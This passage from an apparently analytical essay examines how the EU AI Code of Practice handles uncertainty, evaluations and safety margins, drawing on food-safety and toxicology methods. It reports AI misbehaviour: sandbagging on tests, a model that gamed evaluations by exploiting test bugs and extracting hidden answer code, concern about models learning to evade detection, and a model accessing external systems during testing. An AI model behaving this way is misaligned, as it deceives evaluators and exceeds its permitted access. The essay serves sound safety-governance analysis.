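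Signatories may also use expert forecasts for their timelines, but these can go out of date just as quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast made in early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The median prediction was that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within a month, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the forecaster concluded that the prediction was too low.

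### Would a forecast alone be enough in EU law?

If a public authority restricted the signatory's next model solely because a trend line would reach 40 hours in 227 days, the restriction would probably fail in court under the rule against hypothetical risks, because the authority would lack evidence that longer software tasks lead to a particular harm. The forecast itself would be more than conjecture, since the authority could point to published data, a documented method and an outside reanalysis.

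Some of that evidence could come from an experiment in which people attack a simulated network, half of them with help from the current model. If the helped group got much further, and their advantage had grown with each generation of models, the authority would have a plausible account of how the harm occurs, and the forecast would supply the timing.

Forecasts of adoption are also incomplete evidence. If the companion apps are forecast to have ten million users next year, the signatory knows roughly how many people a harmful effect could reach, but it still needs research on dependence to know whether there is such an effect.

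Capability forecasts also differ from the decided cases in a way that the case law does not resolve. Virginiamycin and the neonicotinoids were already on sale, and the doubt was about their effects. A capability forecast concerns a model that does not exist yet, so there is doubt about the model as well as its effects. An authority would find it hard to justify banning the model when it could wait and examine it once built. It could more easily justify requiring the company to prepare, because preparation is much less restrictive than a ban and the time lost by waiting may be hard to recover.

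## How uncertainty is estimated and reported

Once a signatory has a model to test, it can replace some of its forecasts with measurements. These measurements are also uncertain, because a test samples only part of what a model can do and the testers' choices affect the score. The Code sets strict requirements for how signatories run tests (Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3), but much looser ones for how they turn the results into an estimate of risk (Measures 3.3 and 3.4) and how much uncertainty they must report to the AI Office (Measures 7.2 and 7.3).

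### Rigorous tests

Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the Glossary, a signatory can show internal validity (accuracy within the test) through large enough samples, enough statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists), keeping test questions out of the training data, repeated runs under varied conditions, or a close reading of what the model did. It can show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. It can support reproducibility by letting independent researchers repeat the evaluation, or by giving the AI Office its data, code and elicitation techniques.

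An evaluation can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. A multiple-choice virology exam is easy to score and repeat, but a model that passes it may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. The Glossary's examples are optional, so a signatory may leave out statistical significance if it shows internal validity in some other way.

### Models that show too little

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise under-elicitation, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training for the task. The signatory must also test the model with the kind of tools it would have in products, including those only under consideration.

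The same appendix requires signatories to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and underperforms. EU risk assessors have not had to deal with this in their usual subjects, such as pesticides, which may act differently in a field than in a laboratory but cannot detect that they are being tested.

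The word "minimise" does not define when a signatory has done enough, and nobody can prove that a better prompt would not have raised the score. A score is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the model's ability, and the safety margin has to cover how far the true ability may exceed it.

### When no outsider tests the model

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, unless the model is exempt as similarly safe or the signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching for one. The second exception applies only if the signatory searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. A signatory that uses this exception must take into account "the potential additional uncertainty" from the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code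 does not specify how much uncertainty to add, but the Model Report must explain why the exception applied.

This exception applies only when a signatory has looked for a suitable external evaluator and found none, so a signatory that preferred to test alone could not use it. It may become harder to use. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports that at a workshop in July the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. If the Office eventually scores enough evaluators, a signatory will struggle to argue that it found nobody suitable.

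Signatories can choose their evaluators, and Appendix 3.5 does not entitle any particular evaluator to test a model. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, but that decision alone would not breach the Code.

### From scores to a risk estimate

Under Measure 3.3, the signatory models the risk by building on its scenarios to work out the pathways from its model to the harm. A test usually covers only one step of a pathway, so its result can leave the other steps uncertain. For example, a model's good score on laboratory questions is no evidence about whether an attacker could obtain the materials.

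Measure 3.4 then requires signatories to estimate the harm's probability and severity. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another "adequate" format, using numbers, words or both. The examples include a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a pair of ranges, one in percent and one in euros of damage.

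Whichever format signatories use, they do not have to show how sure they are of their estimates. One signatory might call a risk "moderate" after ten careful experiments and another after a single doubtful one, and the two entries would look the same. The Measure requires "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, so the AI Office could argue that a one-word estimate is not enough where better methods exist. But the Measure itself gives a one-word estimate as an example, which weakens that argument.

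### How EFSA deals with uncertainty

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out a stricter approach for EFSA, the EU's food-safety adviser. It defines uncertainty as all limits in available knowledge that affect the range and probability of possible answers. EFSA's assessors must identify the sources of uncertainty in a structured way and report their overall effect on the conclusion. They should use probability to express the combined effect of as many sources as possible, and describe the rest in words.

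Benford and colleagues consider words alone "inevitably ambiguous" and tie each of nine terms to a range of probabilities. The scale runs from "almost impossible" (0–1%) to "almost certain" (99–100%). "Unlikely" means 10–33%, "about as likely as not" means 33–66%, and "likely" means 66–90%.

Assessors are also told to remove words like "high" from the question they are answering, because nobody could check the answer. They are told to remove words like "safe" because these imply a decision about what risk is acceptable. The Code's examples, "moderate" and "critical", are uncheckable in the same way and also imply such a decision.

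If assessors cannot rule out any part of the scale, they report the question as inconclusive. Measure 3.4 does not expressly provide for that answer, although recital (g) concerns risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. A signatory with almost no data must still give an estimate, and can do so most easily with a vague word.

EFSA can estimate probabilities without a record of past events from which to calculate a rate. Its *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, lists the sources of uncertainty and gives probability ranges that the experts agreed by consensus. The report acknowledges that the ranges did not come from precise calculations. This weakens the argument, which a defender of the Code could make, that numbers would give a false impression of precision because nobody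 has such a record for AI-assisted attacks.

### A trial with novices

One contested result shows how much the format matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work related to making a virus. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone through five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off.

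The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. People with AI also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 monitored steps more often than people without it.

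This analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one, because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded. But the trial was too small to rule out a benefit that would matter, so it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

### The trial in the Code's formats

A signatory that used the trial as evidence of its own model's CBRN risk could report it in any of these ways:

| Format | Possible entry | What the AI Office would not learn from it |
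|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Low", based on 5.2% against 6.6%, or "moderate", based on the 1.42 estimate | Which of the two results the word rests on |
| Qualitative matrix | "Probability: unlikely", "impact: high" | What "unlikely" means |
| Quantitative matrix | A range for yearly probability and a range for damage in euros | How much of each range comes from the trial |
| Probability distribution | Success 1.42 times as likely, with 95% of the distribution between 0.74 and 2.62 | How a change in laboratory success affects the chance of an attack |

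The distribution preserves most of what the trial found. The trial supplies only a small part of the quantitative matrix, although the matrix looks more complete. Suppose the signatory thinks that the yearly chance of a successful attack by novices without AI is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 (both figures are invented). The pooled analysis of the three core tasks gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range from about 0.0007% to 0.24%, so the high end is roughly 340 times the low end. The starting guess accounts for a factor of 100 and the trial for a factor of 3.4.

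If a signatory published "0.0007–0.24%" without this breakdown, a guess would look like a measurement. With the breakdown, the AI Office could see that research on how often people attempt such attacks would reduce the uncertainty more than another laboratory trial would.

### What a food-safety assessor would ask next

An assessor trained on EFSA's guidance would first replace a vague question, such as "Does the model provide uplift?", with one that an experiment could in principle answer, such as "Would novices with this model complete a typical task at least twice as often as novices without it?"

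The published figures allow a rough estimate for mid-2025 models. If the ratio of success with AI to success without it follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a multiplicative scale) with 95% of its probability between 0.74 and 2.62, the median is about 1.39. The chance that the ratio exceeds 1 is then about 85%, close to the published 85.5%, and the chance that AI at least doubles success is about 13%. On EFSA's scale, it is "likely" that the models helped and "unlikely" that they at least doubled success.

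Those figures cover only the uncertainty inside the statistical model, and Benford and colleagues expect assessors to adjust for everything outside it. For this trial, an assessor would probably list at least these:

- **Age of the models.** Companies have since released more capable ones.
- **Skill of the users.** Participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. A determined attacker might get more out of the same model.
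- **Simplified work.** Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. How that affects the benefit from AI is unclear.
- **Type of user.** The trial covers beginners, not trained biologists.

The first two probably mean that the trial understates what a current model could do for a motivated novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a "worst-case" estimate. For a late-2026 model, an assessor might widen the 13% answer on doubling to something like 10–66%, or report it as inconclusive. If the assessor could not put a number on an uncertainty, they could not call it "minor" either, because that word is a judgement about size.

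Expert forecasts can be badly wrong. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before the results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% without it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the predicted gap did not appear. This is a reason for humility about EFSA's method. It also supports the method, since the error came to light only because the forecasters had given numbers rather than a word like "moderate", which nobody could have shown to be wrong.

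### Newer evidence on biology

No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory experiment with 2026 models, but other evidence has changed how the first trial can be interpreted. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. They also found that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the obstacle may already be shrinking. Many people had assumed that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, which a better chatbot would do little to fix.

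Studies of computer-based tasks have found larger effects than the laboratory trial did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on biosecurity tasks than novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. Neither result invalidates the laboratory trial, because the three studies measure different things, but a signatory that cited only one of them would give a misleading picture.

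The reanalysis could also require a signatory to update its Model Report, because Measure 7.6 includes developments that undermine the external validity of its evaluations among the grounds for an update. A signatory that relied on the 2025 trial to argue that novices gain little would now have trouble defending that argument for a 2026 model.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (a randomised controlled trial) recommends running such trials every six months, the same as the Code's usual interval for updating Model Reports. It also warns that long studies do not fit commercial release schedules. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, while the novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to reach publication. Results from such trials will therefore usually be for models older than the one a signatory is about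 to release.

### One model, three results

The novice trial was uncertain mostly because few people succeeded. In another recent case, the uncertainty came from a decision about scoring. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the time horizons described earlier. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

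| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The interval in the first row excludes the estimates in the other two, which illustrates the warning in EFSA's guidance that a single statistical model captures only part of the uncertainty. If OpenAI had a tier at 40 hours, like the invented one in the earlier forecasting example, the AI model would be below it by the first method and above it by the other two.

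The best way to score cheating depends on the risk. For the risk that a model automates ordinary research, counting cheating as failure makes sense, because an employer gains nothing from a faked result. For cyber offence, finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment is close to the skill that worries regulators. For loss of control, the cheating is itself evidence, since the Code requires signatories to evaluate a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A signatory that used one score for all three risks would lose information about at least one of them.

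METR still judged, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but an EFSA assessor would want a probability attached to it because the most direct measurement had failed.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared the model's misbehaviour. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A signatory could easily treat a test that finds no misbehaviour as a reason to reduce its uncertainty instead.

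OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The Code's definition of independence requires evaluators to be free from the signatory's control "in reaching conclusions", which METR appears to have been. Control over what evaluators may publish is a separate issue. Measure 7.4 addresses it only partly, by including their reports in the Model Report as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

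### What the AI Office has to receive

Measure 7.3 expressly requires an explanation of uncertainties only about how people would use the model and integrate it into AI systems. The Model Report must also include the risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results, how the testers scored them and elicited the model, comparisons with human performance where available, and the limitations of the safety mitigations. At least five random samples of inputs and outputs must accompany each relevant evaluation. Measure 7.2 also requires details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would fail.

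Nothing here expressly requires a confidence interval or the result under a different scoring rule. The AI Office has a good argument for requesting both, because Measure 7.3 covers "any information relevant to understanding" the results, and the items listed after that phrase are only a minimum. It is hard to understand a ratio of 1.42 without its interval, or an estimate of 11.3 hours without the other two estimates.

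Timing is also a weakness. An interim Model Report needs to contain only the information under Measures 7.2 and 7.5, so the Office could receive the signatory's reasons for releasing a model up to 15 business days before the test results those reasons rely on.

The public sees even less, because Signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, only where necessary, and may remove sensitive material. Other published documents show that stating uncertainty is possible. METR's earlier report, *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, gives a range of 75 to 350 minutes next to its point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra is more mixed. OpenAI disclosed that it counted refusals as successes but, as Martino Lena noted, did not present this choice as a judgement.

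Under EFSA's guidance, that scoring choice would count as "conservative", meaning that it deliberately errs towards overestimating the danger to allow for uncertainty. It would be more informative if OpenAI also gave the score with refusals counted as failures. The gap between the two scores would show how much the choice mattered, and a large gap would mean that the testers still did not know what the model could do.

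## How wide a safety margin must be

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to leave room for error in their risk estimates by applying a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size or unit.

### The margin in Measure 4.1

A signatory adds the margin to the tiers or other criteria it sets in its Framework. It must justify how its use of them "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. That is a high standard for a decision based on tests that may show too little, so the justification depends heavily on the margin.

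As Samwald and colleagues drafted it, the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for problems in three areas:

- The sources of the risk can change after the assessment, for example when users find better prompts or connect the model to new tools.
- The assessment can be flawed, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full ability.
- Safety and security mitigations can fail, for example when attackers get around a filter.

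The Measure mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the flaws in assessments. This is the most useful phrase in the provision because it points signatories to past assessments as a source for the size of the margin. Suppose a company retested its last five models with better tools and found that their pre-release scores could have been 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 points higher. It could hardly defend a margin of 2 points for the next model. Even a margin equal to the average gap, 7.4 points, would have been too small for two of the five.

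Mitigations need a different kind of allowance. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests in testing, so 50 in every 1,000 get through. If a new trick cuts the share it stops to 80%, 200 get through. A signatory that plans for 80% has a margin even though its model's capability score has not changed. Appendix 3.3 requires evaluators to test whether attackers can defeat the mitigations and to consider how likely the mitigations' effectiveness is to change, which gives the signatory some data to work with.

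The position of the tier matters as much as the margin. A signatory with a tier at 60% and a margin of 20 points stops at a score of 40%, as does one with a tier at 50% and a margin of 10 points. The AI Office therefore can't judge a margin without asking why the signatory put the tier where it did.

### A score of 38%

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signatory tests a new model for cyber offence. The model scores 38%, and the signatory's next tier begins at 50%.

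| Allowance | Adjusted score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | Below the tier |
| 10 points for under-elicitation | 48% | Below the tier |
| 10 points for under-elicitation and 8 for expected improvement | 56% | Above the tier |

The 8 points allowed for later improvement decide whether the model reaches the tier. A signatory that left them out would be ignoring one of the Code's examples, "capability improvements after the time of assessment". It could reply that it will test again before the improvement arrives. If the 8 points build up evenly over six months, the model will take about six weeks to gain the 2 points between 48% and the tier. A new test after one month could therefore replace much of the allowance, but a test after six months would come too late. The Code does not link the width of the margin to the time until the next test, although it would make sense to.

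If the 10 points are the average gap between first scores and later ones, then 48% is only the best guess of the model's present ability, and the true figure could easily be higher. A safety margin has to be larger than the expected error. If the signatory used the largest gap in the record above, 14 points, the adjusted score would be 52% before the signatory allowed for any improvement.

Chance is another source of error. If the model solves 19 of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%, so its upper end is above the tier. With 500 tasks and the same 38% score, the interval is about 34% to 42%, but adding 10 points for under-elicitation brings the upper end back to 52%. Adding up the worst case for every error would exaggerate the danger, because the worst cases are unlikely to occur together. But under-elicitation and later improvement both push the true ability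 above the score, so they cannot cancel each other out.

A model that crosses the tier needs stronger safeguards, but it is not automatically kept off the market. If the margin is too wide, these safeguards may needlessly slow the release or block legitimate security researchers.

### How toxicologists got their numbers

Toxicologists set safe doses for people from experiments on animals. They traditionally find the highest dose at which the animals show no harm and divide it by an uncertainty factor, 100 by default. The 100 is the product of a factor of 10 for people being more sensitive than the test animals and another 10 for some people being more sensitive than others.

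The highest dose of the sweetener aspartame that caused no harm in long-term animal studies was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives the EU's acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram. For an adult of 70 kilograms, that is 2,800 milligrams a day, or 9 to 14 cans of a diet drink containing 200 to 300 milligrams each.

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor in 1954 as a judgement, with little data behind it. In the 1990s, the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each 10 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a substance and one for how strongly the tissues react. For the difference between species, he set these parts at 4 and 2.5. The 4 roughly matches the difference in metabolism between rats and people, since a rat's runs about four times as fast per kilogram. Studies of how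 volunteers and patients process medicines gave some support for the factor for differences between people.

The split lets assessors replace a default with a measurement. If studies show that rats and people process a substance at the same rate, the 4 becomes 1 and the total factor falls from 100 to 25. If people process it much more slowly than rats do, the factor rises.

Missing data also raise the safety factor. EFSA recommends an extra factor of 2 when only a medium-length rodent study is available to judge lifelong exposure, which raises the default factor from 100 to 200. Since 1996, US pesticide law has required an additional factor of 10 to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different factor is safe. A manufacturer with poor data therefore gets a lower exposure limit, which gives it a reason to pay for better studies. A signatory with little data faces no such automatic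 consequence under Measure 4.1.

For substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, EFSA generally assumes that no dose is certain to be safe. It takes the dose linked to a small, measurable increase in tumours in animals (10%, using the lower confidence limit of the dose) and divides it by the amount people consume. The result is the margin of exposure. In 2005 EFSA's Scientific Committee advised that a margin of 10,000 or more would be of low concern. The 10,000 is the usual factor of 100, multiplied by 10 for differences between people in how cells repair DNA and control their growth, and by another 10 because the starting dose already causes some tumours.

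The margin for acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food, falls far short of this. EFSA's 2015 assessment used a starting dose of 170 micrograms per kilogram a day. Average adults consumed about 0.4 micrograms, a margin of 425, and the most exposed small children about 3.4 micrograms, a margin of 50. In 2017 the EU required food businesses to take steps to reduce acrylamide, but it did not ban chips. A fixed number can therefore show that a risk needs attention without determining the response.

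Some critics of the default factors argue that multiplying several cautious factors produces limits far stricter than necessary. But Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp argue in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) that the factor of 100 does not represent a worst case and leaves no margin for exposure to mixtures of chemicals.

Another criticism of the traditional method is that a study with few animals can easily miss a harmful effect, so a poor study may lead to a higher "safe" dose. EFSA now prefers to start from the lower confidence limit of a harmful dose, because a small study produces a wide interval and therefore a stricter limit. AI tests have the same defect, since weak testing produces a low score, and adding a fixed margin may still leave the model below the tier. The equivalent remedy is to start from the upper end of the score's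 confidence interval. In the example, the 50-task test would then put the model above the tier, and the signatory would have a reason to run a larger test. This corrects only for chance, so weak elicitation would still need its own allowance.

The factor of 100 itself cannot be transferred, because one hundredth of a 50% tier is 0.5%, and almost any useful model would score higher. A ratio makes more sense on METR's scale of task length. METR's figures may be off by a systematic factor of 2.3. Dividing the 40-hour tier from the forecasting example by that factor gives a cut-off of about 17 hours, and a 12-hour model would still fall below it.

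Toxicologists can compare how many substances affect animals and people, whereas nobody has a similar record linking AI test scores to real harm. But companies can already measure how much their own first scores understate what later testers achieve, so they could base at least part of an AI safety margin on data.

### Similarly safe models

Appendix 2 also uses a safety margin when comparing models. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, and so be exempt from some duties, if it meets three conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight, state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also not know of any other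 difference that would materially increase the risk. Where measurement errors or missing information about the reference model create uncertainty, the signatory must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

"Sufficiently wide" sounds stricter than the "appropriate" of Measure 4.1, but it also has no number. It is hard to reconcile with the benchmark rule, which permits signatories to disregard small differences. Suppose the reference model scored 38%, the new model scores 39%, and either score could be wrong by up to 4 points. The increase looks minor, but the true scores could be 34% and 43%. To exclude any increase, the signatory would need the new model to score 30% or less. This stricter reading gives the margin a purpose, because a signatory that accepted 39% by disregarding the small difference would not be applying the margin at all.

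An error in judging a model similarly safe is hard to correct because the provider is then exempt from external evaluation and from giving outside evaluators free access, the checks that might reveal the error. If the model is judged similarly safe for every identified risk, the provider also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months.

A reference model must meet one of two conditions. Either it has gone through the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report, or it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that signatories know enough about their own models.

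A model released in June 2025 can become a safety benchmark for harmful manipulation even if nobody ever tested it for that, because the absence of known problems is accepted in place of an assessment. Similarly, EU food law does not require novel food authorisation for foods that people in the EU ate in significant amounts before 15 May 1997. But many of those foods had been eaten for generations, while some of the eligible models had been available for only a few weeks. The "long safety record" in the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms is also much more demanding than this.

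The rule for older models may do limited harm in practice, because the most capable models of late 2026 are well ahead of those of mid-2025 and would fail the benchmark comparison. It mainly helps signatories releasing smaller models. Newer reference models raise a different problem, because a model that qualified as similarly safe can apparently become a reference once it has completed its own assessment. If each new model scored one point higher than the last, and the signatory disregarded each increase as minor, the fifth new model would score five points above the original. Appendix 2 does not expressly require a comparison with the first model in the chain.

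If a reference model loses its status, for example because evidence of a serious risk emerges, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. During that time, the new model may stay on the market under the lighter rules, unless the evidence also undermines the case that the new model is safe.

### What companies have published

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) contains the most developed rule. It required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" each capability threshold. The company ran comprehensive tests when a model's performance had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in computing power, or when six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Testers had to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next round of tests, and the policy included "headroom" in case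 someone modified or stole the model and improved it. Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

The policy gave no figure for the margin, but if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it and add stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Under this rule, the signatory in the invented test would have to add safeguards unless it had good reasons to exclude the 56%.

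According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy set fixed capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place, but Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. The policy uses some numbers to define thresholds. For example, AI reaches one threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the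 cost. The policy does not set a safety margin for the uncertainty in such a judgement.

Anthropic also declines to promise that it will follow the industry-wide recommendations whatever its competitors do. This fits poorly with Measure 4.1, which requires the margin to suit the risk, because a competitor's lax safeguards do not make a signatory's own tests more accurate. However, Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so its margin under the Code may be more specific. When it decided to sign, Anthropic described the Code's Frameworks as building on its own policy.

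OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of its Framework under the Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". That rule is about how well safeguards work, but the phrase does not specify how much failure OpenAI allows for.

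OpenAI has nevertheless applied a margin in practice. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Its safety rules may change soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting them after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

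Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares such policies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, with Measure 4.1. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in 2024, aimed for an "adequate safety buffer" between its early warning tests and a dangerous capability level. The February 2025 version turned this into an "alert threshold", meant to signal that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber offence in 2025 without reaching the dangerous level, and the company sped up work on safeguards in response. The alert threshold comes close to linking the margin to the interval between tests, which the Code does not do.

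xAI's framework of August 2025 has actual figures. The company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These are limits on how a model behaves, so they do not replace the capability tiers that the Code requires for the four specified risks. But limits like these could easily include a margin. If xAI wanted to allow for attackers doubling the rate of forbidden answers, it could aim for 1 in 40.

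METR has published template frameworks based on the Code for companies to adapt. The template language refers to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty", which hardly goes beyond Measure 4.1, so a company that copied it would still have to work out its own margin. In the November 2025 version, METR (2025) warned that it did not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduced risks to acceptable levels.

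### Fixed margins or discretion

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's testing schedules come closest to a quantified margin, but even they leave its width to judgement. This makes margins hard to compare and lets a company choose a width after seeing the score. In the invented case, a signatory that wanted to release its model could leave out the 8 points for improvement and call the remaining margin appropriate. A fixed margin would prevent this. It would also mean the AI Office didn't have to argue about every model separately, and it could widen automatically when data are missing, as the factors in toxicology do.

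There are also serious arguments for discretion. Ten points may be a huge difference in ability on a difficult test of laboratory work but a trivial one on an easy quiz, so a uniform figure would suit neither. A signatory could get around such a figure by choosing a test on which its model scores low. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Martino Lena considers it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. Too wide a margin can do harm as well, since safeguards against biological misuse can obstruct vaccine research.

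These objections are strong against using one number for every test, but weaker against a default method for setting the margin. The AI Office could ask signatories to start from the upper end of the confidence interval, then add the largest gap between first and later scores in their own records and the improvement they expect before the next test. A signatory could use a smaller allowance if it had data to support it, just as a chemical company can replace a default factor with a measurement. Signatories with no records would have to use figures from others or accept a wider margin.

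The Code already provides the basis for such a method by referring to the historical accuracy of similar assessments. No single company has tested enough models to produce a reliable figure, so signatories would need to pool their results. They could do this through the Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission says they have set up, with the AI Office as chair, to help them apply the Code coherently. If each member reported its pre-release scores for a model and the best scores anyone had obtained from that model six months after release, the Taskforce could produce a first estimate of how far pre-release tests underestimate what models can do.

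## Who must prove what, and who decides, when doubt remains

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory decides for itself whether to go ahead with a model after testing it and adding a safety margin. It may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable by its own criteria. Under EU pesticide and nature-conservation law, by contrast, a public authority decides before the product is sold or the project starts, and remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

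### The decision under Measure 4.2

Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* also makes doubt a reason not to release a model, at least on a literal reading. Signatories "will only proceed" if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". A signatory with inconclusive tests has not determined this, so it has to stop. The duties to restrict, mitigate and reassess begin when the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", which covers risks that nobody can judge as well as those that are plainly too high.

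The Measure covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. If researchers cannot establish halfway through training that continuing is safe, they have to deal with the problem at that point.

A signatory in doubt can choose a limited release. Suppose its model is good at finding flaws in software, and it cannot tell whether its filters would stop criminals. It could first give access to a few hundred vetted security companies. It would have to assess that limited release separately, but filters too weak for millions of anonymous users may be good enough for this group. The group's use of the model would also produce evidence for the next release decision.

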